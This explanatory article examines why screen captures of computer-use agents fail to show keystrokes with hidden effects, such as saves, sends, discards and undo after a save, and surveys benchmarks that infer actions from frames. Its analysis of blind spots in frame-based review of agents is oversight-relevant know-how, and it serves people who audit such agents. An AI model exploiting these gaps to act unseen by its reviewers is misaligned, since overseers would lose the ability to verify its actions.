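# Keystrokes that screen captures of computer-use agents do not show

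## From the agent's keystroke to the picture of the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through mouse and keyboard input and receives screenshots of the result. The model only reads and writes data, so a second program, the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and returns pictures of the screen. Developers use such agents for tasks such as filling in forms, testing applications and gathering information from websites.

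A frame is a captured image of the screen, either a screenshot or a still from a recording. Frames are most of the information the model has when it picks its next action, and they are the obvious place for a person to check afterwards what the agent did. But a typed letter appears on the screen only if a program receives the key and draws the letter. Programs respond to many keys in other ways, such as saving a file, sending a message, submitting a form or copying a paragraph, sometimes without changing the picture. A password field usually shows the same dot for every character.

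### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the exchange between model and harness as a loop. The developer's application sends Claude a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude replies by requesting one or more actions from a fixed set of 17. The application runs them in order, typically inside a container or virtual machine, and returns one result for each. Claude reads the results and requests more actions, until it replies without requesting any.

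Three of the 17 actions press keys. "Type" enters a string of text, "key" presses a key or a combination such as Return or ctrl+s up to 100 times, and "hold_key" keeps a key down for up to 300 seconds. Only the screenshot action and the zoom action, which captures part of the screen at full resolution, have to return an image. For a keystroke, "OK" is enough. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude clicks a box, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot, all in a single reply, so there is only one image for a click and sixteen characters. The "OK" means that the harness ran the request, but doesn't show what the application then did, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking.

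The other large developers' tools work in much the same way. OpenAI's computer tool has a "type" action for text and a "keypress" action for keys, and the application returns a screenshot after it has run the whole batch of actions. Google's Gemini 3.x models can request "type", "press_key", "key_down", "key_up" and "hotkey". Google's "type" also has an optional setting that presses Enter after the text, so a single request can fill in a search box and submit it. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends that the model write a short program that controls the mouse and keyboard through a software library, so the keystrokes are lines in a script.

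Agents could do much of this work with the mouse, since most commands also have a button or a menu entry. But Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends considering keyboard shortcuts or the Tab key for tiny checkboxes and system tray icons, because the model may miss them when it clicks. A shortcut is a key or key combination that triggers a command instead of entering text. Developers therefore sometimes steer agents towards shortcuts, which are the keystrokes least likely to appear in a frame.

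### One keystroke, stage by stage

Suppose an agent has edited a letter in a word processor and now needs to save it with Ctrl+S. The model writes a request for that key combination, which is the requested action, but nothing has happened on the computer yet. OpenAI warns developers that its tool marks a call as "completed" when the model has finished writing it, and that the developer's application still has to carry it out.

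The harness then turns the request into input, which is the executed action. On Linux it can use xdotool, a command-line program that simulates keyboard and mouse input through an extension of the X11 display system, according to Arch Linux's *xdotool* manual page. Because models and input tools spell key names differently, the harness does some translation. Harnesses also differ in how they press keys. One of OpenAI's sample handlers passes a key combination to xdotool in one command, while another sends a separate key-down for each key and then releases the keys in reverse order.

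The translation can also add or lose keystrokes. Google's sample handler presses a select-all combination and Backspace to clear the field before typing any text, although the model requested neither. The sample has code for clicks, typing and navigation but none for "hotkey". If the model requests a hotkey such as Ctrl+S, the sample presses nothing, prints a warning for the developer, and returns a result that contains no error.

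If the harness does press the keys, the operating system has to pass them to a program. The delivered input is the set of key events that the focused application receives. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* describes how this works on Windows for a physical keyboard. The keyboard sends a scan code, a number that identifies the physical key. The driver maps this to a virtual-key code, which identifies the key's purpose on any keyboard. Windows puts both codes into a message, places the message in a system-wide queue, and then moves it to the intended program's queue. The program takes the message out and hands it to the window procedure, the code that decides how a window responds.

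The input may then have an effect, which is a change in the application, file, account or system. Microsoft notes that a typical window procedure handles only a small subset of the keystroke messages it receives and ignores the rest. For example, Ctrl+S saves the document to disk in a word processor, but the same input does nothing when delivered to a program without that shortcut.

The screen is not involved until this step, when the application redraws any parts of its window that have changed. The harness then captures the display and often shrinks the image, because the models accept pictures only up to a certain size. Anthropic gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display, which is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 screenshot. An asterisk in a title bar would shrink by the same factor.

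The frame therefore comes after five earlier steps and shows only the last of them, the redrawn screen. Anyone working from the frame has to infer the other four. A harness can also record the early steps in an input log, a time-ordered record of the requested or executed actions.

### Keyboard focus

A click request includes a button and a screen position, while a typing request contains only text. In an example from OpenAI, the model clicks at x = 405, y = 157 and then types "penguin" without giving coordinates. The commands that reach the operating system differ in the same way. OpenAI's sample handlers turn a click into an instruction to move the pointer to a point and press a button there, but they turn a keystroke into an instruction to press a key, without a location.

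Keyboard focus determines which window and control will receive the next keystroke. On Windows, Microsoft explains, the window with the focus receives all keyboard messages until the focus moves to another window. A user can move the focus by clicking or pressing Alt+Tab, and a program can move it between its own windows without user input. Microsoft lists the contents of a keystroke message as the virtual-key code, the scan code, a repeat count and a few flags, such as whether the Alt key was down, but does not list a screen position.

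Web pages follow a similar rule. Under the web standard for input events, the target of a key press is the focused element. If no element has focus, the target is the page's body, or its root element if there is no body. In the bug report *Keyboard events should specify their target when more than 1 document exists*, jyasskin quotes this rule and points out that "the body element" is ambiguous when there is more than one document.

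When clicks go wrong, Anthropic suggests drawing the model's predicted clicks on the screenshots to see what the clicks were aimed at. This works because a click lands at a point, and the screenshot shows what was there. (Claude may leave the coordinates out of a click, but the click still lands at a point, wherever the pointer is.) Ctrl+S has no point to draw, so a viewer has to work out where it went from signs such as a highlighted title bar, a blinking text cursor or an outline around a button. These signs are often good enough, but they can be faint, and the text cursor may be in the "off" half of its blink when the harness takes the screenshot.

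Tool designers can direct keystrokes to a specific place. The older Gemini 2.5 model had a "type_text_at" action that included coordinates, and Google's sample handler clicks there before typing. The Gemini 3.x "type" action has no coordinates. Arch Linux's manual describes an xdotool option that sends keys to a window by its identifier, but the OpenAI handlers described above don't use it. Another OpenAI example has a small desktop with one text editor, and the driver focuses the editor before every action. Without such a measure, the keys go to whatever has the focus, which may not be the intended target.

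### Different states, same frame

A little notation makes it easier to say what a frame leaves out. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of how well models reconstruct what happened between screenshots, write the state of a desktop as a list of five parts:

s = (v, h, p, r, c)

Here v is the visible interface. The hidden application state, h, includes the keyboard focus, the current selection, the clipboard, and edits that a program holds in memory but has not yet written to disk. The persistent state, p, covers files, saved documents and attachments. The runtime state, r, records whether programs are alive or have hung, and c is the context of the task, including corrections and safety constraints. A frame o is a rendering of the state:

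o = R(s)

Suppose two computers have the same finished letter open in the same word processor, but the agent has saved it only on the first. The two states differ in h, because only the second machine holds unsaved edits, and in p, because only the first has the new text on disk. If both machines lose power, only the saved letter survives. Yet Pillai and colleagues point out that the two screens may differ by just one character in the title bar. They also mention saves that change no visible pixels. In that case R(s₁) = R(s₂), although s₁ and s₂ are different states.

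If two states of the computer produce the same frame, any rule that infers the state from the frame alone must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. A sharper screenshot or a better model would not help. An observer can still guess well by using other knowledge, for instance that this agent nearly always saves its work before moving on. But that guess is based on the agent's habits, so it would be the same even if the agent forgot to save.

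### Three kinds of missing trace

Some keystrokes go unseen because the harness took the screenshot before the application had redrawn its window, a confirmation message appeared and disappeared between two frames, or the change happened in a window behind another one. A better-timed or wider capture fixes all of these. The harder cases, which are the subject here, are keystrokes that can't be identified even from a capture of the right window at the right moment. Let T(s, a) be the state that results when action a happens in state s.

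A keystroke can leave the screen unchanged, so that R(T(s, a)) = R(s). Saving does this in any program that does not mark unsaved documents. Copying does too, because Ctrl+C changes the clipboard, which is hidden state. The frames before and after the keystroke are then equally consistent with no keystroke at all.

In other cases the screen changes but a viewer cannot read the change. The clearest example is a masked input field that shows dots in place of the typed characters. A viewer can see that somebody typed eight characters but not which eight, and zooming in does not help because the characters were never on the display. (Some masked fields show nothing, so the screen does not change at all.) Small text can also become unreadable when the harness shrinks the screenshot, but zooming helps there because the text was on the display. Anthropic lists tab titles and status-bar text among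 the things that Claude may need to zoom in on, and programs commonly use these to show that a document has unsaved changes.

The remaining possibility is a change that is legible but fits several keystrokes, so that R(T(s, a)) = R(T(s, b)) for two different actions a and b. For example, a dialog box asks whether to apply some new settings, and in the next frame it is gone. Enter would have closed it and applied the settings, and Escape would have closed it and discarded them. If the settings show nowhere else on the screen, the two outcomes look the same. Strictly speaking, the dots in a password field also fit this formula, since every character produces the same dot, but the program hides those characters on purpose, while the overlap in the dialog box is unintentional.

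Pillai and colleagues encountered this overlap when they built their test. They recorded people working on a Linux desktop, cut the recordings into pairs of frames from before and after a single action, and had a reviewer discard every pair that did not point clearly to one action. Of 2,732 candidate pairs, 1,550 remained. The discarded pairs include clicks and drags as well as keystrokes, and the reviewer rejected some because of slow redrawing or a stray notification, so the count does not measure how often keystrokes are ambiguous. The test contains only pairs that a person could decipher, yet the best of the eight models named the exact keys for fewer than half of the keyboard commands.

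## Shortcuts whose effect the screen does not show

Whether a shortcut has a visible effect on the screen depends on how the program responds to it. Most of the examples below come from email programs, because their makers publish long lists of shortcuts and a single keystroke can send or delete a message.

### Saving

According to Mozilla, Ctrl+S in the email program Thunderbird saves a draft when the user is writing a message, but in the main window it saves the selected message as a file. Saving a message as a file normally opens a dialog box, which a frame would show, while saving a draft leaves the same text in the same window.

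Once a draft is saved, the next frame can look the same whether the user pressed Ctrl+C, pressed Ctrl+S again, or pressed nothing. If a mark for unsaved changes, such as an asterisk in the title bar, disappears while the text stays the same, the program has very probably saved the document, but the user may have clicked "Save" in a menu, or the program may have saved automatically. Gmail saves drafts automatically as the user writes, as the software company Ablebits explains in *How to recover a deleted draft in Gmail*, so a saved draft there is not evidence that the user pressed Ctrl+S.

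### Deleting and archiving

Google's list of Gmail shortcuts includes "e" for archive, "#" for delete, "!" for report as spam, "m" for mute and "b" for snooze. All five take a conversation out of the inbox, so its row disappears and the rows below move up.

Archiving, deleting and snoozing all remove a Gmail conversation from the inbox, but they have different effects. APH's *Using JAWS with Gmail in Standard View*, a training guide for people who use the JAWS screen reader, explains that an archived message stays in All Mail while a deleted one goes to Trash. A snoozed conversation comes back to the inbox later. Gmail usually shows a brief notice naming the action, but once the notice has gone, the inbox looks the same whichever action was taken.

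Other programs also use similar shortcuts for moving a message to the trash and deleting it permanently. In Thunderbird, Del moves a message to the trash and Shift+Del bypasses the trash, which Mozilla's list marks with the warning "no Undo!". Microsoft's *Keyboard shortcuts for Outlook* lists the same pair of keys. A program may ask for confirmation before it deletes a message permanently, and a frame captured then shows the prompt. After the user confirms, the message list is one row shorter, as it would be after an ordinary deletion.

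Gmail's single-key shortcuts work only if the user has turned them on, and users can assign the keys to other actions. A viewer who sees the "archived" notice can't be sure that the agent pressed "e", because it may have pressed a different key or clicked the Archive button.

### Sending, and a compose window that closes

Ctrl+Enter sends a message in Gmail, Outlook and Thunderbird. It also sends the message and closes the composer in the Vivaldi browser's email client, according to Vivaldi's *Tip #359*. In Thunderbird, Ctrl+Shift+Enter sends the message later. Both Thunderbird shortcuts close the writing window, so a viewer who sees only the main window afterwards may not know whether the message has been sent yet.

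Gmail makes a good worked example. Suppose an agent has written a new message to a supplier, confirming an order, in a small compose window on top of the inbox. In the next frame the compose window has gone. At least three keystrokes could have closed it:

- Ctrl+Enter sends the message, according to Google's *Guide for screen reader users switching from Basic HTML view*.
- Esc closes the window and keeps the draft. Jean, in *Pressing esc by mistake while composing discards the mail*, a post on a forum for the GNOME desktop, describes doing this by accident in Gmail and finding the half-written message among the drafts.
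- Ctrl+Shift+D discards the draft, according to the same guide from Google. A discarded draft does not go to Trash, as Ablebits warns.

The frames compare as follows, assuming that Gmail had already saved a draft automatically and that the sidebar is open.

| | Ctrl+Enter | Esc | Ctrl+Shift+D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compose window | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Notice at the bottom left | "Message sent", with Undo | No "Message sent" notice | A discard notice, with Undo |
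| Number beside "Drafts" | Goes down by one | Stays the same | Goes down by one |
| Inbox once any notice has gone | As before | As before | As before |
| The message itself | Sent to the supplier | In Drafts | Deleted |

For the first few seconds, the notice is the best cue to whether a message was sent or discarded. *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023) describes the "Message sent" notice and the Undo option to its right. Discarding a message also produces an Undo option in the same corner, so the two outcomes look alike if the harness has shrunk the screenshot until the bar is visible but its words are unreadable.

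After the notice disappears, the number beside "Drafts" still shows whether the message was kept as a draft, but not whether it was sent or discarded. Those two outcomes differ most in their consequences, because the supplier gets the order only if the message was sent. In both cases the inbox looks the way it did before the agent started writing. A sent reply is easier to confirm, because Gmail adds its text to the conversation, where it stays visible if the conversation is open. For a new message, somebody has to look in the Sent folder.

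The same key can have a different effect in another program. Jean's complaint was about Geary, an email program for GNOME, where Esc discarded the message and the only sign was a brief "discarded" notification. In the bug report *pressing Escape or Save while composing an email results in data loss*, a Geary user describes losing two finished messages to Esc. The user then tried the "Save and Close" button, and Geary discarded that message as well. A viewer who saw the click on "Save and Close" would have had good reason to think the draft was safe.

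Documentation for the new version of Outlook is unclear about what Esc does to a new message. Microsoft lists it as the key to "close a new message", while the University of Missouri System's *What are the keyboard shortcuts in New Outlook and Calendar?* lists it as the key to "discard a new message". The window closes in both descriptions, so a frame of the closed window doesn't show which one is right.

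### Submitting with Tab and Enter or Space

Users can also send the message from the keyboard without a dedicated shortcut. According to APH, pressing Tab in Gmail's message field moves the focus to the Send button, and further presses move it to a menu of more send options and a button for attaching files. The space bar activates the focused item, so Tab followed by Space leads to the same frame as Ctrl+Enter or a click on Send. Before the user presses Space, the only visible change is the focus indicator on the Send button, typically a thin outline.

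APH notes that Ctrl+Enter works from the message field but not when the focus is on the Send button. Each of the two methods works on its own, but an agent that combines them by pressing Tab and then Ctrl+Enter doesn't send the message. The compose window stays open in this case, so the mistake is visible in the next frame.

A miscounted Tab press can be hard to see. One of Anthropic's examples is a single request that presses Tab four times. If the same batch of actions then presses Enter, no frame in between shows which button had the focus, and a miscount by one activates the neighbouring button.

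In Gmail's settings, saving a change and discarding it can look the same on the screen. Suppose an agent changes the period for cancelling a sent message from five seconds to 30. Google tells keyboard users to press Tab until they reach "Save changes" and then press Enter, after which the focus returns to the list of conversations. The Cancel button next to "Save changes" also leads back to the list, which does not display the cancellation period. Unless a frame catches a confirmation notice, the captures do not show which button the agent pressed. A user would find out only by trying to take back a message after the original five seconds had passed, for example ten seconds after sending it.

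### Undo and redo

When undo works, it restores an earlier state of the document, and the screen looks as it did then. Other parts of the computer's state may not change back.

The redo history is the simplest case. Many editors keep a list of edits and a position in that list. Let n be the number of edits in the list and k the number that are currently in effect, so that the screen shows the document after the first k edits. The keys then work like this:

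- Ctrl+Z lowers k by one.
- Ctrl+Y raises k by one, provided that k < n.
- A new edit first erases everything after position k, then adds itself to the end of the list.

Suppose a document has five edits, all in effect, so n = 5 and k = 5. An agent types an unwanted "x", which raises both numbers to 6. If the agent then presses Ctrl+Z, k falls to 5 while n stays at 6. If it presses Backspace, both numbers rise to 7, because deleting a letter is also an edit. Either key restores the text to what it was before the "x", but the result of the next keystroke can depend on which one the agent pressed.

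| What happened | n, k | Ctrl+Z would now | Ctrl+Y would now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never typed "x" | 5, 5 | Reverse the fifth edit | Do nothing |
| It typed "x" and pressed Ctrl+Z | 6, 5 | Reverse the fifth edit | Bring back "x" |
| It typed "x" and pressed Backspace | 7, 7 | Bring back "x" | Do nothing |

In the notation introduced earlier, these are three states with different hidden parts h and the same frame R(s). Many real editors group several typed letters into one edit. Some also have a redo button that is grey when there is nothing to redo, which would reveal the middle case, but the first and third would still look the same. The effect of Ctrl+Y also varies between programs. It is redo in Thunderbird, while Microsoft lists it for the new Outlook as "repeat the most recent action" when editing text and as the way to reach the folder pane elsewhere.

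Saved files are a more serious case because Ctrl+Z normally changes only the open document, not the copy on disk. If an agent changes a price in a contract from 100 to 1,000, presses Ctrl+S and then presses Ctrl+Z, the screen shows 100 again but the file still contains 1,000. Anyone who then opens or attaches the file gets the wrong price. An asterisk may show that the document has unsaved changes, but it does not show what the file contains.

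Programs that save automatically will soon save the version left after an undo. Whether the earlier text survives depends on the service. Google Docs keeps a version history, so other people who can edit the document may still be able to see text that an agent typed and then removed. Gmail keeps no such history for drafts, and Ablebits says the earlier text is typically gone once Gmail has saved over it.

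A message can't be undone once it has left. Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* explains that Gmail's Undo option relies on a delayed send. Gmail waits five seconds by default, or 10, 20 or 30 if the user chooses, and clicking Undo during the wait cancels the send and brings back the compose window. Afterwards there is no other way to recall the message, according to University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. An agent could still paste the same text into a new compose window, and the screen would look as it did before the message was sent, but the recipient would still have the first copy.

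### How often agents press shortcuts

Anthropic suggests keyboard shortcuts for dropdown menus and scrollbars, as well as for tiny checkboxes and icons. Claude can have trouble operating dropdown menus and scrollbars with the mouse, and developers who run into this can prompt it to use shortcuts instead. There is some evidence that Claude doesn't always choose shortcuts without being prompted.

The evidence comes from *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026), an accessibility study of how closely computer-use agents work the way blind people do. The researchers asked eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people to each complete the same 60 everyday tasks on a Windows laptop, with 12 tasks each in web browsing, document editing, media, system operations and work across several applications. A recorder captured mouse and keyboard input from the operating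 system alongside the screen video, so the keystroke counts do not depend on what was visible. The participants' recordings total 40.4 hours and 158,325 events.

The researchers then gave the tasks to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, under three conditions. In the default condition, the agent had a mouse, a keyboard and a view of the full desktop. In the keyboard-only condition, it had no mouse and a screen reader was running, but it still worked from screenshots. In the magnifier condition, it had both input devices but saw the screen at 150% magnification. The table gives per-task averages for the participants and for Claude.

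| | Hotkeys | All keyboard actions | Mouse actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 0.8 | 21.0 | 51.9 | 99.1% |
| Blind and low-vision people | 13.6 | 179.4 | 0.0 | 84.6% |
| Claude, default | 0.0 | 67.1 | 37.6 | 78.3% |
| Claude, keyboard only | 7.0 | 210.6 | none available | 41.7% |
| Claude, magnifier | 8.1 | 241.8 | 64.6 | 28.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no hotkeys in 60 tasks when it had a mouse and a normal view. It clicked menu items and toolbar buttons, and it typed out long web addresses where sighted people usually copied and pasted. It used hotkeys when pointing became impossible or difficult. In the magnifier condition, for instance, it often opened programs by pressing Win+R, which brings up a box for typing a program's name. This fits Anthropic's advice, which is also about cases where the mouse works badly. But the model is from 2025, and a newer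 one or a prompt that asks for shortcuts could give quite different numbers.

The default agent may have pressed keys with hidden effects even though its entry in the hotkey column is zero. The researchers counted only combinations of a modifier, such as Ctrl or Alt, with another key. The count therefore includes Ctrl+S and Ctrl+Enter but leaves out Esc, Delete, Gmail's "e", and Tab followed by Space. The default agent pressed Tab or an arrow key 22.5 times per task.

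The blind and low-vision participants used hotkeys most in document editing and in tasks that involved several applications, where hotkeys made up about 11% of keyboard actions. One participant pressed 211 hotkeys while formatting a Word document, and another completed the same task in 39 actions altogether. Frequent hotkey use does not mean an agent is skilled. Qwen pressed 13.4 hotkeys per task in the keyboard-only condition, nearly as many as the blind and low-vision participants, but completed none of the tasks. Most of its hotkeys were Alt combinations, as it kept cycling through the open windows with Alt+Tab in search of the right application.

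By default, Gmail waits five seconds before sending a message, during which the user can click Undo. Claude took about 325 seconds per task in the default condition, with a limit of 50 steps, or at least 6.5 seconds per step on average. An agent working at that pace could receive a screenshot showing "Message sent" and an Undo option, but click Undo after the message had gone.

Unlike the agents, the participants who used screen readers listened for confirmations such as "Saved" or "Submitted", and often repeated an action to make sure it had worked. In all three conditions, Claude sometimes completed every step except the last, for example by exporting a document to PDF without clicking "Save". Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found these failures by watching the recordings, and judged success partly by whether the required end state was visible on the screen. That test is reasonable for a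 chart in a spreadsheet but much weaker for a forgotten Ctrl+S.

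## How much can be inferred from the frames alone

Inverse dynamics means working out an action from the frames before and after it. The name comes from robotics, where a forward model predicts the result of an action and an inverse model infers the action from its result. Researchers who build computer-use agents are interested because the web holds millions of hours of screen recordings that don't record which keys the person pressed. If a model could fill in the keys, the recordings would become training data. The researchers' tests of such models also show how often anyone could recover an agent's keystrokes from its screenshots.

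### Evidence and habit

Let o be the frame before a keystroke, o′ the frame after it, and k a key that might explain the difference. Bayes' rule gives

P(k | o, o′) ∝ P(o′ | o, k) P(k)

The left side is the probability that the key was k, given both frames. On the right, P(o′ | o, k) is the likelihood, the probability of the second frame given the first frame and a press of k. P(k) is the prior, the probability of k before the second frame is taken into account. It can depend on the agent's habits, its task and the first frame. The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

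In an invented example, an agent has selected a paragraph in a text editor that does not mark unsaved changes. The agent presses one key or combination, and the next frame is identical. In earlier sessions, the agent pressed Ctrl+C at such moments 60% of the time, Ctrl+S 20% and Delete 20%.

| | Prior | Likelihood of an unchanged frame | Product | Probability given both frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
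| Ctrl+C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Ctrl+S | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Delete | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frames rule out Delete, which would have removed the paragraph, but they don't help distinguish Ctrl+C from Ctrl+S. Ctrl+C is still three times as likely as Ctrl+S, as it was before the second frame, because of this agent's habits. For an agent with the opposite habits, Ctrl+S would be more likely given the same two frames.

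An observer who always picks the likelier key here will be right 75% of the time but will miss every save, so a fairly good overall score can hide complete failure on one key.

### Desktop-Delta Bench

Desktop-Delta Bench, a collection of before-and-after frames from Pillai and colleagues, is the most direct test on ordinary desktop software. The recordings cover 50 office tasks in about 15 applications, including a word processor, a spreadsheet, a terminal and web browsers. One program logged the mouse and keyboard while another captured the screen at 10 frames per second. For each logged event, the test uses the last frame before and the first frame after a one-second window around the event. Letters typed within a second of each other count as one text entry, and a combination such as Ctrl+S counts as one action.

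The model receives the two frames without any description of the task. It must choose one of five families of action (click, drag, scroll, text entry and key command) and then give the details, such as the position of a click or the exact keys in order. Key commands include both shortcuts such as Ctrl+S and special keys such as Enter, Escape and the arrow keys. The correct answer comes from the input log.

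In July 2026 the researchers tested four closed models and four open-source ones, each at two settings. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on text, reproducing it exactly in 84.4% of 135 cases. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best on key commands, naming the exact keys in 46.4% of 112 cases. The other closed models scored between 33.0% and 40.2% on key commands, and the open-source models between 2.7% and 19.6%.

Key commands were only 7.2% of the 1,550 pairs, so one case moves the score on them by almost a point, and the margin of error on Gemini's result is about nine points either way. That margin is too wide to rank the closed models with much confidence, but it is far smaller than the gap between keys and text, since Gemini got about 80% of the text right.

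Real captures are probably harder than this test. The reviewer dropped ambiguous pairs, so the test should not include saves that changed nothing on the screen. As an illustration with two invented figures, if the reviewer discarded as many key commands as they kept, and Gemini would have guessed a tenth of the discarded ones correctly, its score on the full set would be about 28%. The researchers also allowed up to three retries per pair and kept the best result, which can only raise the scores.

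Why did the models fail on pairs that a person could decipher? Part of the trouble is that they often did not recognise a key command as one. The usual measure here is F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 for recognising a key command was 0.66, compared with 0.96 for a click. When the frames don't show whether somebody pressed Ctrl+B or clicked the bold button, "click" is the safer guess, because 71% of the pairs were clicks.

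Another task in the benchmark hints at how much context can add. Models had to put three screenshots in order, with or without the instruction the person had been following. Of the 463 sets of screenshots, 106 came from recordings about hidden state, such as saving a document and reopening it to check the edits. On those 106, the instruction raised every one of the eight models' average scores, by between 0.5 and 9 percentage points. Over all 463 sets, it helped three models and hurt five. The gains on the hidden-state sets are small, but they fit the formula, in which knowing what someone was trying to do matters most when the screen shows little.

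### Labelling tutorial videos

As part of a project to turn online tutorials into training data, Song, Song and colleagues (2025, *Watch and Learn*) trained a model to predict the action between two consecutive screens. They collected about 600,000 training examples by having an automated browser perform actions on live web pages and save the screens before and after each one. On a test with 100 new examples of each type of action, the model got 86% of typing right, including the text itself, and 95% of clicks, with an overall average of 91.7%.

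The 86% is close to Claude's 84.4% on Desktop-Delta Bench, but the typing was simpler. According to a supplement to the conference version, *Watch and Learn* (2026), the browser took its text from a list of roughly 5,000 common English words. A model trained on such text learns a strong prior for common words, which helps when a letter is hard to read but would help much less with an order number or an unusual surname.

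These figures don't cover shortcuts, because the model's six actions are click, release, scroll, type, wait and move. If a tutorial's presenter presses Ctrl+S and the screen stays the same, the best-fitting label is "wait", which the model gets right 97% of the time in the test. Ctrl+S has a prior of zero in the formula, so the model cannot output it whatever the frames show. Song and colleagues later labeled 53,125 videos, of which 12,829 are about programming tools, where shortcuts are common.

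*UI-Oceanus* (2026) has a similar gap. Its prompt for inferring an operation from two images lists only click, input and scroll as atomic actions, though the model may also describe the operation in words.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) infers actions, including key presses, from video clips in two stages. First, a detector marks when each action starts and ends and labels its type. A second model then uses that part of the clip to predict details such as which key the person pressed. Both are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, fine-tuned on screen recordings with matching input logs.

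The researchers tested the detector on 23 hours of new recordings with 20,282 logged events. A detection counted as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the real event at all. The detector found 64% of the typing but only 8% of the 842 key presses. It reported 177 key presses, of which 40% were real. Lu and colleagues attribute this to "subtle visual evidence". Too few training examples may also have contributed for shortcuts, which made up only 2,570 of about 772,000 events, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the data also contained almost 139,000 presses of single keys.

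For the second stage, reviewers checked 500 predictions on YouTube tutorials that the model had not seen. They accepted 67.1% of the 73 typing predictions and 36.2% of the 47 key-press predictions. YouTube videos have no input log, so the reviewers accepted a prediction if the action would plausibly have produced the change on the screen.

This rule considers how well a key press explains the frames but ignores how probable that key press was beforehand. Suppose the presenter pressed Ctrl+C, the model answered Ctrl+S, and the screen did not change. A reviewer who followed the rule could accept Ctrl+S, because it would also have left the screen unchanged. The model may therefore have named fewer than 36.2% of the key presses correctly.

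The table compares the three projects by type of action. For Desktop-Delta Bench, it gives the best F1 any model reached in recognising the type.

| | Pillai and colleagues: recognising the type (F1) | Lu and colleagues: detecting the action (F1) | Lu and colleagues: details judged plausible | Song and colleagues: action and details correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.96 | 0.82 | 71.3% | 95% |
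| Drag | 0.76 | 0.62 | 36.6% | Not a category |
| Scroll | 0.72 | 0.86 | 73.5% | 93% |
| Typed text | 0.95 | 0.75 | 67.1% | 86% |
| Keys and shortcuts | 0.66 | 0.14 | 36.2% | Not a category |

Keys and shortcuts rank last in every column that includes them, though in one they are only just behind drags. The difference between 0.66 and 0.14 is harder to interpret. In Desktop-Delta Bench, the model is told that exactly one action took place, while the VideoAgentTrek detector has to find the action in a longer clip. Pillai and colleagues also removed the ambiguous cases and used much stronger models. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

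A detector that misses 92% of key presses can still be useful for training. Lu and colleagues ran their system on 39,000 videos and trained an agent on the output, raising its success rate on a set of desktop tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. With so many examples, the agent could learn a lot from the clicks and typing alone. Someone checking whether a particular agent sent a particular message can't make up for a missed key press with other examples.

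### Operations instead of keys

Models are better at identifying what changed in a document than which input changed it. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that watches people work in Excel and suggests faster methods, for example when somebody runs find-and-replace repeatedly. The system takes one frame every five seconds and asks GPT-4.1 to list what the user did.

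They tested it on 25 recorded sessions in which people worked through 14 short tasks, such as inserting a row, editing a formula or renaming a sheet. The average F1 was 90.5%. This score is for spreadsheet operations, so bolding a cell with Ctrl+B counts the same as bolding it with the toolbar button. The test also concentrated on operations that leave a visible change in the workbook.

The model missed bold text in 58.3% of the sessions where somebody applied it, and a changed font colour in 35.7%. It missed a renamed sheet in only 5.0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the misses to both the gaps between frames and the subtlety of the changes. But bold text normally stays bold, so the next frame would usually show it, and the model failed to detect it. A better model or a closer look at the frames could fix this kind of miss, but not one where the frames are identical.

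The five-second interval between frames came from a pilot. With a frame every second, the model reported the same action repeatedly, because one action often lasted several seconds. With a frame every ten seconds, it missed brief events such as pop-up messages and quick double-clicks.

### Whether more frames help

Newer systems work from continuous video or from frames a fraction of a second apart. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* is an open model that takes ten frames, sampled at five per second, and lists the mouse and keyboard actions they imply. It can name shortcuts such as Cmd+S, the Mac equivalent of Ctrl+S. Its F1 was 0.86 on 44 hand-checked clips of people using Macs, but this single figure doesn't show how well it does on shortcuts. p(doom) warns that the model can miss or hallucinate actions that leave no visual evidence. One would expect both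 errors from the formula, because without evidence the model can only rely on what people usually do.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a much larger effort, in which the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings that contractors had labelled, then used it to label 11 million more hours. The model processes all the frames in a stretch of video together. It fills in the actions it predicts with the most confidence first, then uses them to help predict the rest.

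Seeing later frames matters because the effect of a keystroke may appear only later. Standard Intelligence gives the example of Cmd+C, which nobody can label until the copied text is pasted. The invented example from earlier shows how this works. After the two identical frames, the probability of Ctrl+C was 0.75 and that of Ctrl+S was 0.25. Suppose the agent pastes the selected paragraph further down within the next minute. Say this happens half the time after a Ctrl+C, but only 5% of the time after a Ctrl+S, when the clipboard happened to hold the paragraph already. Then

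P(Ctrl+C | paste) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

If a minute goes by without a paste, the calculation becomes

P(Ctrl+C | no paste) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.61

If a paste is visible, the agent almost certainly copied something earlier. If no paste appears, the observer is less sure than before that it did. Later frames can also show that the agent saved a document, for example if the agent closes it and the program does not ask about unsaved changes.

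If the recording runs for ten seconds after the keystroke and nothing on the screen changes, the observer has 300 extra frames at 30 frames per second. Each would look the same after Ctrl+C as after Ctrl+S, so the likelihood is still 1 for both keys and the odds are still three to one. Extra frames help only if some would have looked different had the agent pressed the other key.

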